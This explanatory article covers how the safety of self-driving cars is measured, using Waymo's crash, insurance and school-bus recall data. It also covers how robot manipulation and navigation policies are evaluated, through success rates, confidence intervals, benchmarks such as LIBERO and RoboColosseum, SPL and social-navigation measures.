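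Crashes are closer to what people care about than disengagements are, but counting them fairly is difficult. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Those reports include minor bumps that a human driver would not report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

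Waymo publishes a running comparison based on methods from its peer-reviewed studies. It constructs the human side as follows:

1. Take police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
3. Match the severity of the crashes, for instance by comparing only those that injured someone or set off an airbag.
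4. Raise the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
5. Count crashed vehicles per mile, instead of crashes per mile, on both sides.

A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. The national rate is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the company look much worse than it is.

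Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit every city. With the correction, Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and without it, about 74% fewer.

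The weighting by district is harder to check from the totals. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is also lower in San Francisco, but much of its larger advantage there comes from the higher benchmark. Against the Los Angeles benchmark, its San Francisco cars would show a reduction of 73% instead of 90%. The San Francisco benchmark is the right one if it accurately represents the streets Waymo uses, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can test this.

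### Waymo's results to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table combines all five areas compared: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits, a standard method for counts of rare events. They assume that the human crash rate is known precisely.

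| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. If three unknown crashes turned out to involve serious injuries, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

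The advantage also varies by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, introduced the eleven crash types that Waymo still uses. In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. These account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

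Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was to blame. This is sensible, because a car that often stops abruptly may cause other drivers to run into it. However, the total does not show whether the 88 crashes were caused mostly by other drivers' mistakes, mostly by awkward braking by Waymo's cars, or by a mixture of the two.

An earlier study shows why crash rates should be reported with an interval. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The present figure of 0.67 doesn't establish that safety has declined, because the early rate came from about three crashes and the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2. The human benchmark has also risen, from 2.80 to 3.77, as Waymo has moved into different areas and changed its method.

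### Insurance claims and independent checks

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police data. A liability claim is made against whoever is supposed to have caused the damage, so it also contains some information about fault. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 3.8 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. According to Waymo, property damage claims were 76% lower and the service "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims.

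The first study's finding of no injury claims in 3.8 million miles does not rule out a true rate of up to about 0.8 per million miles. A second study, covering 25 million miles, did find some injury claims, but 92% fewer than for human-driven cars, along with 88% fewer property damage claims. When it compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment, the reductions were still 90% and 86%, so the newness of Waymo's cars does not by itself explain the difference. The studies were not independent of Waymo, and three of the first study's six authors had also worked on the company's crash studies.

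The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Researchers reviewed the crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes.

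Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With that many crashes, chance alone gives a range of about 59% to 75% for the reduction, and judging which crashes people would report adds further uncertainty. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction for all police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. These figures don't contradict Waymo's headline results, because they cover a different period and much milder crashes, but they show that the size of the safety improvement depends on which crashes someone counts.

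IIHS mainly criticized the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the others. IIHS concluded that the data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Its own analysis was independent, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage and the companies' crash reports.

Another objection is that Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while Britain's is based on careful drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on present-day roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The difference may not matter much for injury crashes, because careful drivers would need to have fewer than about 18% of the average driver's injury crashes to match Waymo.

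Some of Waymo's miles also have no passenger, which leaves one fewer person to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by as much as injuries have. This argument is convincing for the overall result.

Waymo's reply about extra traffic is less careful. Waymo argues that its service could raise the total number of crashes only by increasing total driving by more than 80%. But as in the example of the British town, the effect on total crashes depends on how much of Waymo's mileage replaces human driving. At 18% of the human injury crash rate, each Waymo mile that replaces a human-driven mile offsets the added risk of about 4.6 new Waymo miles.

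### What the mileage can and cannot settle

Deaths are the outcome people most want to compare, but they are too rare for a reliable comparison at the mileage self-driving cars have driven so far. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was lower than the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Suppose the fleet has no deaths at all. If its true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1.09, that chance has to be no more than 5% at a rate of 1.09. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rn* has to be about 3:

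n = 3 / r = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of this figure, but reaching it will not be enough, because the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A measure that ignores fault has to include this crash, even though nobody would reasonably blame the Waymo. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 578 million.

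Even a fleet with a true death rate 80% below the national rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death over 275 million miles, and so of missing the target. If its rate were only 20% below the national rate, showing the difference reliably would take more than 10 billion miles.

The national rate is also the wrong comparison for Waymo because it includes deaths on rural roads and freeways as well as city streets, and because it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts crashed vehicles. A fair comparison needs a benchmark for fatal crashes on the same streets. Waymo has published one but says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

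Waymo has easily driven enough miles across its present cities combined to show that it has fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers. The mileage is not enough to measure reliably the death rate separately from serious injuries, the safety of freeway driving, or the rate of serious injuries in some cities. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same 8.6 million miles and would have a 15% chance of having none.

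The totals also don't show whether the latest software is safe, because they combine every version since the service began. At Waymo's present rate, a new version would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If the new version had doubled the risk, a standard statistical test on those miles would fail to detect the increase about three times in ten, and the test would be almost useless for serious injuries.

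### Passing stopped school buses

One software update made Waymo's cars behave dangerously, but the crash figures did not show it. In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side while children get on or off. Drivers must stop and wait because a child may be about to cross the road.

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had long included a feature to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove past while its lights were still flashing.

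The main events were:

- **22 September 2025:** the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus.
- **17 October:** NHTSA opened an investigation in response to media reports, as recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed a correction in all the affected vehicles.
- **10 December:** Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.
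- **12 January 2026:** a Waymo passed another school bus in Austin while children were boarding.
- **9 November 2026:** NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked.

Before the recall, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. In one violation, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

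Waymo reported that the illegal passes had caused no collisions, and that its sensors could still detect pedestrians as the cars went past. That is relevant, but the absence of collisions in 25 passes is weak evidence of safety. If one pass in every thousand ended with a car hitting a child, a risk most people would consider outrageous, the chance of at least one collision in 25 passes would still be only about 2.5%.

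The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different cause for the January case. The car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. This would not have counted as a crash or a disengagement, since the car hit nothing and the software stayed in control throughout. Counting illegal passes captures the problem whether the software or a person advising it makes the mistake.

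A fair comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, so people break this rule too. Waymo's safety board considered human violation rates before deciding on the recall. Even if Waymo's cars broke the rule less often than the average driver, they would still not meet the standard of a careful driver who always stops.

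NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that, according to the regulator, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (quoted in St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the period includes the summer holidays.

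Two other recalls in 2026 also started with a behaviour. NHTSA warned in one notice that Waymo's software might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and in another that it might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the second fault.

### Leading and lagging measures

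Crashes, injuries and insurance claims are lagging measures, because they record harm after it happens. Leading measures record events that may come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking, system failures and traffic violations, and can give earlier warning. In the school bus case, Waymo decided to correct the software 38 days after the first known violation, while a count of serious injuries over the same distance would not have revealed the problem.

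A leading measure is useful only if it rises when the risk of harm rises. The best evidence of such a link is for near misses by human drivers. In the early 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted about 100 private cars with cameras and sensors and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Guo and colleagues found in 2010 that the frequencies of crashes and near crashes were strongly related, which supports using near crashes when there are too few crashes to analyse. The finding does not establish a fixed ratio between them, so a 20% fall in near crashes need not mean a 20% fall in deaths.

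It is also uncertain how far the relationship applies to software. A person's near misses and crashes often have the same cause, such as looking away from the road. But one driverless car might brake hard for harmless objects and rarely crash, while another might fail to detect a particular kind of obstacle and hit it without braking. A count of hard braking would give the first car a bad score and miss the second car's fault. If regulators ranked companies by this count, some would probably tune their cars to brake later, an example of Goodhart's law.

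Counting violations has a different weakness, because rules vary in how much they protect people. Stopping briefly in a bus lane and passing a school bus with its lights flashing are both violations, but a total that weights them equally is nearly meaningless. School bus violations are a good leading measure because it is clear how one could kill someone, so regulators can act on them without knowing exactly how often they lead to crashes.

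The new Californian data could help test the other measures. Researchers could check whether companies with more hard braking or system failures per mile have more injury crashes in the following months, on similar roads. They would need to do this separately for each company, since the causes of hard braking may differ between companies' software. Until such studies exist, a fall in hard braking is a reason to look more closely at a fleet, but not evidence that the fleet has become safer.

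Crash counts also need detail about what happened. According to NHTSA, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. This counts as one crash in the injury total, as would a bump that left another driver with a sore neck. To learn whether the car should have been going more slowly, investigators have to examine its speed, what its sensors could detect and when it began to brake.

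## Success rates in robot manipulation and navigation experiments

Waymo has evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but researchers often judge a new robot on ten or twenty attempts at a task. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Researchers use it mainly to compare policies, which are programs that turn camera images and other sensor readings into movements. A typical claim might be that a new policy puts a cup on a shelf 90% of the time and an older one only 75%.

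A success rate rarely means the same thing in two papers. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robots with fingered hands. Of these, 98 defined success, but no two used the same definition. One counted a grasp as successful if the robot held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required half a second in simulation. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 did not report how many trials they ran.

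### What has to be fixed before a trial

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, move the cup about above the table for a few seconds, then put it down and tip it over. Two of the three people watching called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend writing the success criterion beforehand, in enough detail to settle such cases. The behaviour's designer should write it and someone else should score the trials, because a second person is more likely to find gaps in the criterion.

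To judge whether "the robot put the cup on the shelf" is true, testers would have to settle at least the points in the table below. The rules it lists are invented.

| Decision | A possible rule | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Ten marked positions, the same for every policy | One policy gets the easy positions |
| Final state | Cup upright on the shelf for five seconds after the gripper lets go | The cup falls after the tester has recorded a success |
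| Time limit | 60 seconds | A slow policy depends on the tester's patience |
| Human help | Any touch or repeated instruction is a failure | Testers nudge the cup for the policy they like |
| Damage | Breaking or knocking over anything is a failure | A policy sweeps the shelf clear and scores 100% |
| Judge | Two people who do not know which policy is running | Hopes for the new policy affect the scores |
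| Void trial | Only for faults outside the policy, such as a power cut | Testers discard crashes that the policy caused |

Starting arrangements can affect a robot's success rate more than the choice of policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements, and the policies had success rates of 72% and 80%. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing either policy more often from the easy arrangements could have made it look much better. After the laboratory was reorganised, the first policy failed all eight attempts from arrangements where it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20. The researchers could detect the change only because they had recorded the arrangements.

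Reasonable people can choose different rules about damage. In another experiment, Kress-Gazit and colleagues counted a run as successful if an energy bar ended up on a tray, even if the robot had bumped into other things. That rule is acceptable in a laboratory as long as the researchers report it, but a shopkeeper would want a different one.

Rules about which trials to discard can also change the success rate. Abuelsamen describes a simulated experiment in which one hand takes an object from another, with a success rate of 94%. That figure includes trials in which the simulator failed to handle a collision and the object passed through the hand holding it. Most people would discard those trials, since no real robot could repeat them.

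### What twenty trials can show

Suppose the new policy puts the cup on the shelf in 18 of 20 trials and the old one in 15 of 20. The true success rate is the share that would succeed over a very long series of trials, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples because it never goes below 0% or above 100%. For a success rate p in n trials, its limits are:

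(2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 18 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.9 and the limits are (39.84 ± 6.51) / 47.68, or about 70% and 97%. The table shows the same calculation for both policies, and for five times as many trials with the same success rates.

| Trials for each policy | New policy, 90% success | Old policy, 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 53% to 89% |
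| 100 | 83% to 94% | 66% to 82% |

A true success rate of 80% would be consistent with both results, given twenty trials each. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two policies are equally good, because a direct test can sometimes still distinguish them, but here it does not. If the policies were equally good and 33 of the 40 trials succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A Bayesian calculation that starts with no preference gives the old policy about a 12% chance of being better, so the new policy is probably better, but twenty trials each are not enough to establish that.

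The robotics papers in Abuelsamen's survey that reported a number of trials per task or condition most often used ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also uses ten per task, but warns that this gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds half the time. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. Comparing policies with similar success rates takes far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Robot trials may not be independent, because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run of the machine.

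Testers can save some trials by running both policies from each starting position and comparing the results pair by pair. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 such pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points, assuming that the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs, a figure that papers do not report. Nobody has yet run the full protocol Abuelsamen proposes, which also tests unfamiliar objects. Using it to compare two policies on three tasks would take 942 real attempts, or about 16 hours without repairs.

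### Giving credit for partial progress

Partial credit is another way to learn more from each trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored three pancake-flipping policies with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each step. The worst policy served the pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. The rubric showed that the policy had one specific problem, picking the pancake up again, which could not be seen from the success rate alone.

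In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) developed a test that accepts partial scores and lets researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. According to Abuelsamen, the test needed 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 trials scored as pass or fail.

A partial score is still a proxy for success, and it depends on how researchers divide the task. If the cup rubric has separate points for approaching, touching, gripping and lifting the cup, a policy that drops it every time could score 80% without ever putting it on the shelf. Partial scores are better for finding out which policy is closer to working than for deciding whether one is ready to use, so researchers should report the success rate as well.

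### Toyota Research Institute's blind trials

The most careful single-laboratory study is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025). A large behavior model is a single policy trained on many tasks at once. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then tested whether they had an advantage over policies trained from scratch on one task. It also fine-tuned some of the models, training them further on the task being tested.

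The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The real trials worked like this:

1. The evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image.
2. Every policy under comparison made one attempt from that arrangement, in random order. The evaluator did not know which policy was running and reset the objects after each attempt.
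3. The evaluator filled in a rubric, with questions such as whether the robot had grasped the apple or dropped it.
4. Other people checked about 27% of the rubrics. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, and with 6.3% of the rubric answers overall.

Running the policies in random order prevents a change in the light, or a slowly loosening gripper, from affecting one policy more than another. The team also made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of about 50%, because two policies that nearly always succeed are difficult to tell apart. The absolute rates therefore don't show how well the robots would do at ordinary work.

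Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the single-task policies both in simulation and on real robots. The evidence was weaker on individual tasks. Under normal conditions in simulation, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks the models had already seen, clearly worse on 1 and not distinguishable on 12. When conditions differed from those in training, it was clearly better on 10 of the 16. The models also learned new tasks from less data. A fine-tuned model trained to set a breakfast table with 15% of the demonstrations did better than a single-task policy trained with all of them.

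Without fine-tuning, the large models were no better than the single-task policies overall, and they were worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have contributed to these results.

The study also shows how much a time limit can affect success rates. Policies turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation, although simulation should be easier. In real trials the operator decided when to stop, whereas the simulator ended every attempt at a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

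The statistics describe one trained copy of each policy. Training the same model again would give a slightly different policy, and the intervals do not include that variation. The study is therefore strong evidence about the policies Toyota tested, but somewhat weaker evidence about the methods that produced them. The team that built the models also chose the tasks, and blind scoring can't protect against a favourable choice.

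### RoboArena's paired comparisons

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators, rather than developers, choose the tasks. The evaluators, based at seven universities, used the same type of robot arm but chose their own scenes. For each task, a central server assigned two policies without revealing which they were. The evaluator ran one after the other from closely matched starting positions, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained the choice.

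To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers started with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability score. If policies A and B have scores a and b, the chance that an evaluator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises it to 73%. The basic model treats every task alike, but a task that is trivial for both policies provides little information about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how difficult a task is and how well each policy suits it.

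The researchers collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven robot policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, bringing the total to 4,284 attempts, and ranked all seven by average progress. The paired comparisons matched this full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

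This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. But the main argument for variety is still convincing, because 17 tasks in a few scenes are a poor sample if people want a policy to work in many places.

This method gives evaluators less control over test conditions. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator can't easily change only the camera angle, for example, to measure its effect. They also had not tested whether the system could withstand dishonest evaluators, and they name Goodhart's law as a future risk. A ranking also gives no absolute measure of success, since the best of seven policies may still fail most of the time.

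### How near-perfect LIBERO scores fell

Researchers make most comparisons of robot policies in simulation. LIBERO has been the most popular benchmark for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. By 2025, many of these models scored above 95% on it, but their scores fell sharply when two groups made slight changes to the tests.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see, so a model can score well by repeating the movements it learned. The group altered the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Three models that scored above 90% on the original tests scored nearly zero when the objects moved or the task changed, although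 one, π0.5, scored 38% on one set of tasks after the objects had moved.

Individual failures are more revealing than average success rates. Researchers put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood and told a model to pick up the dressing, but it grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing and left its place empty, the model still closed its gripper there. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it picked up the dressing as usual.

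*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for two of the models, and its last column shows the mean fall across all ten.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Mean fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 points |
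| Sensor noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 points |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 points |

The models seemed fairly robust to new wording, so Fei and colleagues checked whether they were using the instruction at all. When given a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT had nearly the same success rate on one set of tasks, and its rate dropped substantially only on the longest tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. A small drop in a robustness test can therefore mean either that the model handles the change or that it never used the information. To tell the two apart, testers need a case where the correct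 action changes.

The original scores accurately measured how often a model could repeat familiar tasks in familiar scenes. They lacked construct validity when people used them as evidence that a model understood instructions or could find objects. A factory with a fixed camera and parts that always arrive in the same place may need only repetition, though its operators would still want to know what happens when a part is missing.

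Newer policies do much better on the altered tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus for the policy it introduces, compared with 98.2% on the original tests. In the 2025 results, the best simple average over the seven changes was about 73%. Some of this improvement is probably real progress, but developers now know which seven changes to prepare for. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer variant, measures how far each policy falls from its own score under clean conditions. This isolates robustness, but it should not replace the absolute score, because a policy that falls from 98% to 80% is still far more useful than one that falls from 50% to 45%, despite the larger drop.

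### Larger evaluations in 2026

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with protections against this kind of preparation. It has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones on three types of two-armed robot. Developers can practise on public arrangements of the objects, but the organisers also check each entry on hidden ones. Three people who do not know which policy is running score every real trial, and developers can appeal. To get a verified place on the leaderboard, developers must release their code, the trained policy and the videos.

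RoboDojo gives each policy only ten real attempts per task, so the scores for single tasks are rough. The real tasks also aren't copies of the simulated ones, so RoboDojo can't show how well simulation predicts reality. Abuelsamen gives a reason for caution about such predictions, citing a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts at a task in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm.

General-purpose AI models now compete with specialised robot policies on these tests. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, 50 times each, and compared the results with leaderboard scores for robot policies. Both groups were judged by the same success criteria, but the general models also received explanatory text that the robot policies did not, so the gap in scores may partly reflect that text.

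*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest physical comparison so far, tested five specialised vision-language-action models and three general models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) on the same tasks. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators ran 5,699 blind paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. A general model faced a specialised one in 901 of these. The general model made more progress in 394, the specialised one in 265, and they tied in 242.

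None of the eight systems succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task, such as stacking or opening things. Operators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 4 or below and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. A single overall figure would therefore depend heavily on how many hard tasks the operators chose.

In a second part of the study, the specialised models first learned each task from 100 demonstrations, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. On a two-armed robot, π0.5 then succeeded 93.6% of the time, far above the earlier figure. This result shows how well a model learns a known task in a known place, whereas the earlier tests measured its performance when given a new task at a new table.

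Even within the second part, it is hard to name a best model. On a single-armed robot, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder in 88% of attempts. The models' rankings also agreed only weakly across types of robot. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks, so they could be compared only by their partial scores, which averaged 13% to 23%.

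Some of these results depend on how operators scored safety stops. They ended any attempt that might have broken something and scored it as zero, which seems fair. But when they abandoned a whole series for safety, they also scored the remaining attempts as zero. LingBot-VLA v2, for example, has a success rate of 0% on a two-armed drawer task after a single attempt. Twenty-five real failures would put its true success rate below about 13%, but one failure is compatible with any rate up to 79%. Nguyen and colleagues mark the result as a safety stop, and "unsafe, stopped after one attempt" is more informative than 0%.

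### Success weighted by path length

For a robot that moves around a building, success usually means stopping close enough to a goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives three metres as the typical limit. Some researchers also report "oracle success", which counts a trial as successful if the robot came within the limit at any point. A robot with high oracle success but low ordinary success often gets close enough to the goal but fails to stop there.

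Neither measure penalises a robot that wanders through every room first. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, which is still a standard measure:

SPL = average over all trials of S × l / max(p, l)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest possible path, and p is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches its goal after 12.5 metres when the shortest path was 10 metres scores 10 / 12.5, or 0.8. A failure scores 0 however close the robot came to the goal. Dividing by the larger of p and l keeps the score from going above 1.

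Success weighted by path length (SPL) combines reliability and efficiency in one number, so a low score does not show which is at fault. *SmallPlan* (2025), a paper on path planning, repeats an example from the original SPL proposal. A robot that succeeds half the time by the shortest route scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A hospital would much prefer the second robot for delivering medicines.

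*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists further faults. A robot can turn on the spot indefinitely without losing points, and the same detour lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one. A two-metre detour gives a score of 0.67 on a four-metre route and 0.91 on a 20-metre one, so scores from buildings of different sizes are not comparable.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path may not be the fastest, because a robot may have to slow down for tight corners. It proposes scoring time instead of distance, so pauses lower the robot's score. That is sensible in an empty building, but if people are walking about, a robot that needs ten seconds to reach its goal and waits another five for someone to pass would score about 0.67, while one that pushed in front would score 1.

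### Measuring how robots behave around people

SPL has no term for a robot's effect on people. Suppose two robots cross a lobby to the same goal, and the shortest path is ten metres. One takes that path and scores 1, although it drives between two people who are talking and forces a man with a walking stick to jump out of its way. The other goes round them, travels 12.5 metres and scores 0.8. The first robot would still score 1 if its goal were a doorway and it stopped there, blocking the way. The 2018 proposal suggested counting contacts with obstacles as an extra measure, but that count would not include this near miss because the robot never touched the man.

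Researchers on social navigation have tried to measure what SPL omits. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) acknowledges that "a crisp definition" of social navigation is still elusive. It sets out eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (making the robot's intentions easy to read), politeness, social competency, understanding other agents, proactivity and fitting the context. It also describes three kinds of measure: people's answers to questions, quantities calculated directly from the recorded movements, and the outputs of models that learn to predict people's judgements.

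These measures can give conflicting results for the same encounter. In the invented example below, two robots each meet a pedestrian in a corridor. Robot A stops in the middle and lets the pedestrian squeeze by, while Robot B keeps moving and stays close to the wall.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the pedestrian while the robot was moving | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | A |
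| Time the pedestrian lost | 4 seconds | None | B |
| Pedestrian's rating for comfort, out of 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Pedestrian's rating for politeness, out of 5 | 2 | 4 | B |

Part of the disagreement arises because the principles can conflict. A robot that keeps well away from people may be safe and still obstruct them, and one that acts early to clear the way may startle someone. The right balance also depends on the place. Passing at 0.6 metres is normal in a crowded station but could alarm a patient who is learning to walk again.

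Each kind of measure also has a weakness. Distances and delays are easy to calculate and repeat, but they are only proxies for how people feel. Questionnaires measure feelings more directly, but volunteers who know they are in an experiment may be more patient than commuters in a hurry. Surveys can also miss people who avoided the robot by taking another corridor. A learned measure can score thousands of encounters without asking anyone, but it copies the preferences of the people who supplied the original ratings. If designers then train robots to raise its score, the score becomes a less reliable measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

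Testers could keep SPL but count a run as a failure (S = 0) whenever the robot makes someone jump aside or blocks their way for more than a few seconds. The first robot in the lobby would then score 0, and the second would still score 0.8. Someone would still have to watch the recordings and decide whether a pedestrian who stepped sideways was avoiding the robot or turning towards the lift.

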